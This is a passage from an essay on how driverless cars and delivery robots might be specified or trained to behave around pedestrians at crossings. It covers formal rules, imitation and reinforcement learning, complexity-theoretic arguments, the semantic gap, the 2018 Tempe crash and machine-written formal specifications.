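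Salem and colleagues fixed this by dropping the condition about the pedestrian's exact position, a change they found sensible in light of German court decisions. But the car then stops for anyone standing on the pavement near a crossing. If there were a bus stop beside the crossing, the car might wait for the people there until their bus came. They suggest adding the pedestrian's posture next, which would require further definitions.

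They count the exercise as a success for their method, because they had written down the assumption that position reveals intention and could see at once what had gone wrong. That's fair, and a good argument for explicit rules over hidden ones. The exercise also shows that a specification can differ from what its writers intend (the *semantic gap*) even when it covers only two scenes and one paragraph of law.

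A defender of formal rules can still propose that engineers prove the car yields whenever `intends(p)` is true, and separately measure how often the car gets `intends(p)` wrong. This division helps show which part to improve, but the proof doesn't reduce the error rate. If the car meets 500 people a day who mean to cross and fails to recognize 1% of them, it drives on in front of five people a day while satisfying its formula on every trip, according to its own sensors.

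Designers could have the car stop for everyone within a metre of the kerb, which would avoid guessing intentions but cause many needless stops. Otherwise, the car has to distinguish a person about to cross from one waiting for a bus. Most people see that difference at a glance, but nobody has defined it satisfactorily, so engineers usually train a classifier on examples. Manas and colleagues conclude that formal rules are often insufficient alone and increasingly need to be combined with learning.

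## The view that machines should learn the behaviour from examples

If engineers need examples to teach a machine to distinguish a person about to cross from one waiting for a bus, they could use examples for the rest of the task too. On this fourth view, nobody has to write down how to cross a street or how to drive past someone who might cross. Engineers record people doing both, and a learning program finds a policy that behaves in much the same way.

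The usual argument for learning from examples comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to describe the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth. Similarly, a driver who slows for a pedestrian may say only that the pedestrian looked about to step out. If pressed, the driver might mention a turn of the head, but plenty of people turn their heads at a kerb without stepping out.

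The economist David Autor named the idea *Polanyi's paradox* in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He says computer scientists try to overcome it by building machines that learn from human examples and so infer the rules that people apply without understanding them. Learning has been much better, though, at getting machines to behave well than at recovering those rules.

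### The left turn

Ten years before Autor's paper, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) used driving as an example of a task beyond programming. *The New Division of Labor* contrasts arithmetic, whose rules everybody knows, with pattern-recognition tasks, whose rules nobody can work out. A truck driver in traffic constantly takes in information through sight, sound and touch. A programmer could begin with a video camera, but a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules to replicate the driver's behaviour.

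A driver turning across oncoming traffic needs a gap, just as a pedestrian crossing the street does, and "turn if the nearest car is more than 5 seconds away" is a one-line rule. The difficulty comes from the other factors, such as somebody crossing the side road the car is turning into.

As a forecast, this proved wrong. The economist Daniel Susskind points out that Autor, Levy and Murnane judged in 2003 that driving could not readily be automated, and that a type of driverless car appeared two years later. He may mean the robots that finished a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005, which did not have to turn across oncoming traffic. But in 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held another contest on the streets of a disused air base, and the qualifying rounds included left turns across moving traffic. Engineers had written most of the leading cars' decision rules by hand. Waymo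 opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several American cities, on trips that routinely include left turns.

Levy and Murnane were wrong if they meant that no program would make the turn. They may still be right that nobody will find rules that replicate a driver's behaviour, because a car can turn safely without turning as a person would.

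Machine learning alone doesn't explain this history, either. The blog Afflictor quotes Autor on two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody knows, *environmental control* and machine learning. Environmental control means simplifying the surroundings until ordinary rules are enough. In a 2015 discussion of the argument for the think tank IEET, John Danaher gives Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots as an example and reports that Autor was sceptical about how far either method would go. Driverless taxis use both. Their detailed maps and limited service areas are a form of environmental control, and closely resemble the limited domains that defenders of formal rules recommend.

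### How engineers make a learned policy

A learned policy is a function with adjustable numbers, usually a neural network with millions or billions of them. It takes in sensor data and outputs an action, such as a steering angle or a path for the next few seconds.

In *imitation learning*, engineers collect pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is a recorded situation and *a* is what the person did in it. A training program then adjusts the numbers to reduce the average of

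−log *π*(*a* | *s*)

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives to the person's action. If a walker went and the policy gave "go" a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 0.1. If the policy gave it 10%, the penalty is 2.3. Nobody has to explain why the walker went.

Imitation is known to be weak in situations that people don't get into, because the recordings don't cover them. Suppose a policy decides what to do every tenth of a second, so a 5-second crossing takes 50 decisions, and each decision has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If mistakes have no lasting effect, the robot makes an average of 0.05 per crossing. But one mistake may leave it somewhere no recorded walker has been, such as stationary on the centre line with a car coming. If it then gets every later decision wrong too, the average rises to about 1.25, or 25 times as many.

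*Reinforcement learning*, which Wang and colleagues used to train their simulated walkers, can reduce this problem because it trains the policy to recover from its own mistakes. Developers often start with imitation and then continue with reinforcement learning.

A machine can also learn to drive without human examples. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy entirely in simulated traffic, where the same policy drove the other vehicles. It covered 1.6 billion km, which would take someone who drives 15,000 km a year more than 100,000 years. The reward depended on events such as reaching a destination, colliding, leaving the road and running a red light. The policy beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests on recorded traffic with human drivers, although it was trained on no human data.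 In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

If a policy can learn to drive among people without examples of people driving, human drivers' tacit knowledge may matter less than the argument from Polanyi requires. But the designers did have to supply a simulator and a reward, and the reward is a short written statement of what they wanted.

Such an objective is a partial specification. Suppose a delivery robot at the kerb scores 1 for reaching the other side, loses 0.01 for each second it waits, and loses *C* if a car hits it. It can go now, with a probability *p* of being hit, or wait 10 seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe. Going scores 1 − *p*(1 + *C*) on average and waiting scores 0.9, so the best policy is to go whenever *p* is below 0.1/(1 + *C*). This threshold is about one in 1,000 if *C* is 100, and about one in 10,000 if *C* is 1,000.

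McCarthy's reasoning model needed a risk threshold that his sketch did not include. Here, whoever sets *C* in the reward also sets that threshold, perhaps without thinking of it that way. The same reward has no term for blocking a kerb ramp, so training on it does not teach the robot to leave room for a wheelchair. Imitation also has a hidden specification, which is to do what the recorded people did, including any speeding.

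### What the examples fix and leave open

Suppose engineers record thousands of people crossing the 7 m street. Every car happens to travel at 50 km/h, and every pedestrian crosses when the nearest car is more than 5 seconds away. At least three rules fit every recording. The table gives the shortest gap each rule accepts, using the looming threshold that suits this street.

| Rule | Cars at 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 60 km/h | 80 km/h |
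|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go if the car is more than 5 seconds away | 5.0 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Go if the car's image grows by less than 0.0056 rad/s | 6.5 s | 5.0 s | 4.6 s | 4.0 s |
| Go if the car is more than 69.4 m away | 8.3 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s | 3.1 s |

The recordings determine what the policy should do at 50 km/h, but not at the other speeds in the table. More recordings from the same street won't help. A robot that had learned the distance rule would set off too late in front of faster cars, like the robot that checked only whether a car had passed the lamp post.

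In practice, the rule a learner adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A network that receives only single images can't measure speed directly and may learn to rely on distance instead. One that receives short video clips could learn any of the three rules. Engineers influence the bias through the network's design. They usually can't tell which rule the network has learned by inspecting it, but they can record more examples on a street with faster traffic.

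Someone has to think of recording the faster street, and many other things like it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty for the networks that detect signs, vehicles and people. Designers can't describe an operational design domain down to the colours and textures in every image, because the combinations are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, therefore treat the description as a guide to where and when to record, and hope that real roads will supply the details nobody listed. The choice of where to record then partly replaces a specification.

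Roads also change after the training data is recorded. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. A policy that then expects the rider to take 5 seconds to cross the street, as a pedestrian would, will be wrong, because a rider at 20 km/h takes 1.3 seconds.

Rare events cause trouble even when they are in the data. Standard training gives each example equal weight, whereas safety engineers measure risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by its severity. If five of 10,000 recordings show a child running into the road, a policy that gets only those five wrong scores 99.95%. Abrecht and colleagues note that designers have to account for severity themselves, by weighting the serious cases more heavily or by including more of them. For those five recordings to count as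 much as all the others combined, each would need a weight of about 2,000. The recordings can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how much worse it is to hit a child than to brake needlessly, which they don't measure.

Abrecht and colleagues write only about perception, but a policy trained on recorded actions has the same problems and at least one more. If most people step off the kerb when the person next to them does, the rule "go when your neighbour goes" predicts the recordings very well, but a robot that learned it would follow a careless neighbour into the road.

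These gaps do not show that learning fails, because each can be fixed, for example by adding examples from another street, adding a new class of vehicle or increasing a weight. But people choose these fixes using knowledge about crossing streets that the original examples did not contain.

### A theorem about learning to be human

A much more general objection is that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, however good the examples are. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Their main target is the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. If the proof holds for human behaviour in general, it also casts doubt on whether a machine could learn from recordings what a driver knows about pedestrians.

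In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free samples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations and human behaviours, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that produces the behaviour is guaranteed to exist and may even be fast, so the difficulty of learning it doesn't depend on people computing anything intractable.

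Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. For each situation, some smaller set *B*ₛ contains the behaviours a human might display. The problem, called *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The method only has to find such a program with probability *δ*(*n*). Both *ε* and *δ* can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*.

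These are low standards. If the only behaviours are "go" and "wait", and people do just one of them in each situation, guessing is right half the time. With *n* = 100 and both *ε* and *δ* set to 1/*n*², the program has to be right in only 50.01% of situations, and the method has to find such a program in only one attempt out of 10,000.

The proof uses an artificial problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. A solver receives a size limit *k* and samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. It is promised that either some efficient program no longer than *k* always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program of that length does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible margin, and it has to determine which. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara that makes this problem intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart that telling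 them apart looks easy.

They then suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method samples from the artificial problem, treating *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, with *K* = *k*.
2. Test the program it produces on new samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

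If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually find a program that beats chance. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, for example, 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If no program of that length beats chance, no attempt can find one. The number of repetitions is polynomial, so the procedure is fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore, no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

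Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any AI system engineers build in the near future will differ from people in exponentially many situations, and will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in undemanding tests. They extend this claim to single capacities, such as perception and problem-solving. They add that engineers can't avoid the result by modelling the mind in pieces, because assembling the pieces would then be intractable. This last argument leaves some room for machines to learn driving, because all the difficulty could lie in the assembly, and each piece might then be easy to learn.

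### Which distribution?

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto posted a reply in November 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, arguing that *D* has two meanings in the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 1 of the reduction, the method receives samples from a different distribution, which could be anything that a fast program can generate. A method might work well on human behaviour but fail on these samples. In that case, the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

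Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and people at a kerb mostly wait for close cars and go when the road is clear. Photographs likewise have a structure that random pixels lack. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of judging such cases by the difficulty of the general problem to calling a particular SAT puzzle hard because SAT is hard in general. The puzzle might be a case of 2-SAT, which is easy.

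The reply also gives a quick way to see that the proof is flawed. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, would prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The same argument would also "prove" that no method can learn to separate dark images from bright ones, or learn the 5-second rule at the kerb.

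Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they meant a method that works for every distribution *D*, and their appendix does require the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can hold on this reading. But it then shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s. Dr. Ingenia needs a method only for the distribution that human behaviour produces.

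Guerzhoy describes several obstacles to repairing the proof. One is that nobody has defined "human-like" mathematically, and a theorist can't reduce a known hard problem to an undefined one. Another is inductive bias. No learner does best on every possible problem, but a learner whose bias suits a particular problem may do very well on it, as convolutional networks do on natural images. The existing proof doesn't involve inductive bias, but Guerzhoy argues that any future proof would have to show that no usable bias suits human behaviour.

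A defender could look for human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption, and no learner could predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key. But this impossibility is uninteresting because it comes from leaving the key out of the data. If the recordings include the person's working, the task may become easy. Learning how people cross a street also depends heavily on whether the recordings include what the walker could see.

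Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as a result about people. It doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. Experience with one task doesn't show this either, because tractability concerns how the work grows with *n*. The Freiburg robot's second classifier was right on 86% of new recordings, far above the accuracy the theorem requires for a choice between two answers, but those recordings covered only a few crossings.

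The reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, but defenders still cite the theorem in its original form. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates what the proof does establish, which is that there are functions that a fast program can sample but no such system can learn. This relies on the standard assumptions that P differs from NP and that fast randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP either.

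Guerzhoy also objects to assuming that P differs from NP here. The Earth is a physical system that produced people who use language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This objection is weaker than the first because it leaves out a third possibility. A problem can be intractable in general and still have easy cases, as the comparison with 2-SAT shows, and evolution had to produce only one kind of language user.

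Even so, no learning method works on every distribution that has a short, fast program behind it, so a method's power doesn't guarantee that it will succeed at a new task. Developers have to test a policy on streets to find out whether it has learned to cross them.

### Recovering the rules

The other hope Autor described was that a machine would infer the rules people tacitly apply. This faces more serious theoretical obstacles. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) describes a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has an error-free list of situations and the behaviour observed in each. She wants a description consistent with the whole list, either of a function (what the person computes) or of an algorithm (how the person computes it). If no suitable description exists, she has to report "none".

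The results are the same for functions and algorithms:

| Length of the description | Is there an algorithm that always finds one? | Is there a fast one? | Can she check a proposed description quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No | No | No |
| Fixed limit | Yes | No | Yes |

Each "no" holds for some of the languages in which the scientist might write her descriptions, but not all. If descriptions can be any length, a search through longer and longer ones can never stop and report that none fits. A length limit makes the search finite, but it can still be extremely long. If descriptions are 20 characters long and use an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings to try, which would take roughly 11 trillion years at a billion a second. A cleverer search might skip most of them, but Rich and colleagues prove that no search is fast in every case. This remains true if the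 person is a very simple machine with few internal states, and if the description only has to fit half the data.

A company that trains a driving policy also starts from situations and behaviours, but its task is easier than Dr. Conjectura's. Dr. Conjectura's description has to fit in an article or a book, while a network can have billions of numbers. The proof depends heavily on this limit on length. If the limit is generous enough to allow a copy of the whole list, the copy is itself a consistent description, and a computer can produce it at once. The copy is worthless as an explanation, and it is also worthless as a policy because it has no answer for the next situation. Engineers therefore test their networks on recordings left out of training. They are satisfied if most of the answers are good, and they don't have to show that no better network exists.

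A hardness result of this kind can matter little to training. Decades ago, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with only three units can fit a given set of examples exactly. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of adjustable numbers, partly because a network much larger than necessary is often easier to fit.

The company also doesn't need to find the process that people use. The walker might judge looming while the robot measures distance and speed with radar. Both could cross safely and make the same choice on every street in the data. That agreement is a problem for Dr. Conjectura, who wants to know which process the walker uses. The company can ignore it until the robot reaches a street where the two processes would lead to different choices, such as one where cars travel at 80 km/h.

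The trained network doesn't give the company a readable rule either. The company's engineers can inspect every number in it, as Turing's experimenter could have inspected the small program on the Manchester computer, but billions of numbers are no easier to read than a recording of the street. Theorists have also proved computational hardness results for finding which parts of a network produce a given behaviour.

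The one encouraging entry in Rich and colleagues' table is that a proposed short rule can be checked against the recordings quickly. An engineer who suspects that people wait for 5 seconds of clear road can test this on a million crossings in moments and look at every case where it fails, such as one where a police officer waved the walker on. The engineer still has to think of the rule and decide, for each failure, whether the rule or the walker was wrong.

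## Can the intended behaviour be written down in full?

When a walker's behaviour differs from what a rule prescribes, an engineer can decide which is wrong only by comparing both with the behaviour people want. Usually nobody has written that behaviour down. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *semantic gap* for the difference between a system's intended and specified behaviour. The specification tends to cover less because it has to be explicit and concrete, while people's intentions are partly implicit and ambiguous.

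Defenders of formal rules hope to close this gap within a limited domain, while defenders of learning hope to leave it open, since a policy can copy what people do without anyone describing it. How realistic either hope is depends on the gap's causes, of which Burton and colleagues name three.

One difficulty is the environment. A street is an *open context*, which Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define as an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to say what the system should do in every set of conditions. Turing's traffic light showing red and green together is an early example of the problem. Streets also change as new kinds of vehicle appear, and Burton and colleagues expect people to behave differently as driverless cars spread, so even a complete list of situations would soon be incomplete.

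Another cause is the system itself. In Burton and colleagues' illustration, a learned detector gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. A requirement to stop for pedestrians doesn't cover an object with a 26% probability of being one. If the designers tell the car to slow down whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 20%, it will slow down in both frames, but presumably also for many road signs.

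The remaining cause is that the machine takes over decisions that used to be left to human judgement. The specification for an ordinary car's brakes states how quickly the car must slow when the driver presses the pedal. It can leave out when to press the pedal, because the driver knows. For a car without a driver, the specification must also state when to brake and what to do when no completely safe option is left.

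*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) compares two stretches of road that look equally clear to a car's sensors. One is a motorway lane beside a queue of traffic. The other passes a school just after lessons end, with a school bus waiting on the left and parked vehicles on the right. A sensible driver slows down near the school because children may step out from between the parked vehicles, though perhaps not during the holidays.

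Engineers could add a rule that limits vehicles to 20 km/h within 100 m of a school from 15:00 to 15:30 on school days. But the rule would not cover days when the school closes early for snow or holds a fair on a Saturday. Ullrich and colleagues think learned systems are a promising way to account for this kind of context, but judge that human drivers are still better at it.

The hard part of writing a specification is giving the intended answer in every situation. A last line of "otherwise, slow down and stop" is enough to guarantee some answer, but that answer will sometimes be wrong, as it was for the delivery robot on the railway tracks in Miami.

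Learning doesn't remove the difficulty. Burton and colleagues point out that engineers who train a policy no longer have to derive a specification, but must show that the learned behaviour meets the intention. To do that, they need some statement of that intention.

### Intended, specified and built

One can picture the gap as three overlapping circles, for the behaviour people intend, the behaviour the specification requires, and the behaviour of the machine as built. In the middle, where all three overlap, there is no problem. Outside it, the circles can disagree in six ways:

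| Intended | Specified | Built | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The car is supposed to stop for a person on the crossing, but its detector takes the person for a road sign |
| No | No | Yes | The car brakes hard in moving traffic for a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window |
| No | Yes | No | The rules make the car wait for a signal from a police officer who has gone home, but the software gives up after a minute and drives on |
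| Yes | No | Yes | The car slows down outside a school at home time because human drivers did so in its training data, though no requirement mentions schools |
| No | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian crosses just before the zebra crossing, where the rules don't count people as intending to cross, and the car hits the pedestrian |
| Yes | No | No | A delivery robot stops on a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs, because nobody thought to require it to keep ramps clear |

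In the first four rows, the machine and its specification differ, so a thorough comparison of the two can find the problem. In the last two they agree, so even a perfect proof that the machine meets its specification would not reveal the problem with the car that hits the pedestrian (from Salem and colleagues' second scenario) or the robot on the ramp (from Emily Ackerman's report in Pittsburgh). The car outside the school is also less secure than it looks, because a software update could remove its habit without failing any test.

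Salem and colleagues require a behaviour specification to represent what its stakeholders want "in all considered scenarios". The word "considered" accurately limits the requirement, since the last two rows contain scenarios that nobody considered in time.

The usual safety standards are of limited help with those rows. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but in both rows every part may be working. A companion standard covers hazards from the intended function. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022) cites an argument by Feth and colleagues that the two standards together can't show that a highly automated car is safe. The car's developers also need a specification of safe normal behaviour.

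### Who counts as a pedestrian?

Nearly every rule about crossings contains the word "pedestrian". Suppose the designers start with the requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 m". To test the car against it, someone has to go through recordings and mark everything the car should have detected.

Defining a pedestrian as a person on foot leaves out wheelchair users. Legislators can add them in a few words, as Arizona's did. The perception requirement needs more than a wider definition, because a detector that has learned to look for legs, or for something at least 1.5 m tall, will miss a seated person whom the law includes. A high overall score can hide these misses, as it can hide failures on the rare recordings of children running into the road. Whoever writes the requirement therefore has to list the groups and specify a separate detection rate for each.

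A child dressed as a cardboard robot for Halloween is still a pedestrian, but may have no visible face, arms or legs. The designers could write "a person, however dressed", which is what they mean but gives testers nothing to measure. They could instead list a hundred costumes and test the car on each, but the list would miss any costume that isn't on it. Much of the difficulty in writing down intended behaviour comes from this trade-off between covering unexpected cases and being easy to test.

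A person pushing a bicycle is on foot but can get on at any moment and cross as fast as a scooter rider. If the requirement divides road users into pedestrians and cyclists, it has to specify which group this person belongs to, how the car should predict their movement if they get on halfway across, and how it should use its earlier observations of them once the label changes.

Reflections cause the opposite mistake, in which the car detects a person who isn't there. A shop window or the side of a clean bus can reflect a clear image of a pedestrian. Radar has a similar problem, and Rueß and Burton mention false echoes from manhole covers. But a rule to ignore reflections would also be wrong. If a parked van hides the kerb, a reflection in the window opposite may be the only sign of a child behind the van, and an attentive driver who noticed it would slow down. The car should therefore treat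 the reflection as evidence of an obstacle somewhere else, not as an obstacle itself.

Designers can avoid some of this by writing requirements that depend less on the word. A car that must not hit anything larger than a football doesn't have to detect whether a box in the road contains a child. It will brake for some empty boxes, which may be acceptable. Predicting what an object will do next is harder to separate from classifying it, and this contributed to a death in 2018.

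### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* notes that the road was dry and had street lighting.

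Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's central finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path". A car at 40 mph (64 km/h) covers about 100 m in 5.6 seconds and needs about 49 m to stop, assuming a half-second response time and moderate braking of 4 m/s².

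The system repeatedly reclassified her, with labels including "vehicle", "other" and, at the end, "bicycle". According to the newsletter summary *Blind Spot*, each change reset the tracking, so the software didn't recognize that she was moving into the car's path. When she was already partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. Moments later, it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan.

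The design also assumed that people cross at crosswalks. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system did not predict that Herzberg would cross the street because she was not at one. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 m away. KPBS (2019) reported that Uber had not designed the braking to avoid an imminent collision. The developers had switched off emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, and relied on the safety driver, who was watching a video on a phone.

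Uber may have written the assumption about crosswalks into its requirements, or it may have left out people who cross elsewhere. Either way, the crash belongs in one of the last two rows of the table, because the prediction software worked as designed and nobody had intended the result.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. If so, engineers could close this particular gap once they knew about it. Burton and colleagues expect specifications to need such amendments after deployment, and later robotaxi recalls have followed the same pattern.

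Part of the repair is to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, which doesn't require a better definition of "pedestrian". The software can then extend the object's path and check whether it leads into the car's lane. This favours requirements that depend as little as possible on classifying objects correctly. This method doesn't help with people who are standing still and about to move, because they have no path to extend.

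### "Careful and competent"

Legislators can use words broad enough to cover cases they haven't thought of. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles, framed with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts use a similar test for careless driving, asking what they would expect of a competent and careful driver.

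The Act's standard of a careful and competent driver covers wheelchairs, costumes and school fairs without mentioning any of them, but an engineer can't test a car against it directly. Under Mobileye's safety rules, for example, the speed at which a car may pass a parked van depends on how fast the designers assume people step out. The Act doesn't specify how fast a careful and competent driver would pass the van.

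Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, find the same ambiguity in the "reasonable care" that drivers must take. Any interpretation of it has to follow social norms, which can change. They also say that some aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and that nobody can currently formalize such requirements.

Engineers who formalize such words choose a meaning themselves. German traffic law, for example, forbids an overtaking driver to endanger anyone coming up behind. The researchers who put this rule into logic first had to define "endanger", a step they called "concretisation". Mobileye did the same for reasonable care. Critics object that its rules aim to stop the car from causing accidents, a weaker goal than avoiding accidents altogether.

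Under the British Act, the ministers who write the principles are the first to decide what the phrase means. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025. According to the timetable announced that year, pilots of driverless taxi services could begin in spring 2026, and the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the phrase is still guidance for the people drafting the principles in 2026, and engineers can't yet run it as a test.

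A regulator then has to decide whether each vehicle meets the principles, and disputes can end up in court. Courts decide one case at a time, normally after somebody has been hurt. Their rulings can improve a specification (Salem and colleagues used German rulings to correct their rule about pedestrians), but only slowly. So the Act leaves the semantic gap open but settles who has to fill it. That is useful because deciding how much risk to accept beside a parked van is arguably a job for public officials rather than a car company.

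The Act also refers to a *level of safety*, which a regulator could interpret as a crash rate. The regulator would then not have to describe the behaviour at all, provided a safety record can replace a specification.

### Specifications when proofs are cheap

For a long time, proving software correct took so much work that few people worried about other difficulties. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Language models now write such proofs well, and nobody has to trust the models, because an ordinary program checks every step. But Donaldson warns that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification.

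*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses interviews with 29 people who verify software. One interviewee called transcribing the user's intent "the bottleneck", because people struggle to put what they intend into any written form. Only seven of the 29 mentioned the difficulty of expressing requirements formally, while 12 named the proof itself among the hardest parts. As proofs take less effort, though, the difficulty of writing down intent is likely to become a more common complaint. Eleven interviewees already said that verification works only where the requirements are well defined, which suggests that it will be hard to apply to street crossing.

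Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that checking specifications is now the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A machine can write a correct program and a valid proof for either reading.

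Experts miss such problems too. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, just as the robot that never leaves the kerb passes verification.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the specifications that six language models wrote for 164 short programming problems. The tests checked whether each specification accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. For 29 problems, both a machine-written specification and a human-written reference passed all the tests, but Yang and colleagues could prove the two equivalent for only 9 of the 29 (31.0%).

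The 31.0% is a lower bound, because a failed proof doesn't mean that the specification was wrong. For 3 of the remaining 20 problems, the proof succeeded in only one direction, but inspection by hand showed that the specifications were equivalent. Counting these three raises the figure to 41%. For the other 17, the prover established neither direction, which may only mean that the prover was too weak.

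*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of 13,716 machine-written files for 762 programming tasks. Each file contained a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. Of the files the verifier accepted, only 42.3% also passed three checks on the specification: that it wasn't trivial, that it gave the right verdicts on sample inputs and outputs, and that it provably matched a reference. One accepted specification, for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so a program given [1, 2] and [3] could return [9].

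Some of the human-written references seem to have been faulty too. Screening flagged 61 of the 762 for review, and reviewers marked 36 of these as probably defective. When the researchers repaired one of them, 10 of the 11 machine-written specifications that had failed to match the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

A specification can also fail to expose a mistake in the code it accompanies. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models had to write a specification from a written requirement and a program that violated it. A faithful specification would have made the program fail verification, but only about a quarter of the attempts produced a correct specification. A crossing specification derived from how existing cars or people behave may likewise fail to expose their mistakes.

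All these tasks are far simpler than crossing a street. They have a clear input and output, and somebody could write a reference. Models are improving quickly, so the percentages will probably rise. But Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that part of the problem will remain however good the models become. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal idea, one needs a formal version of the idea. One then has to check that version against the idea, and so on, until a person judges that they match.

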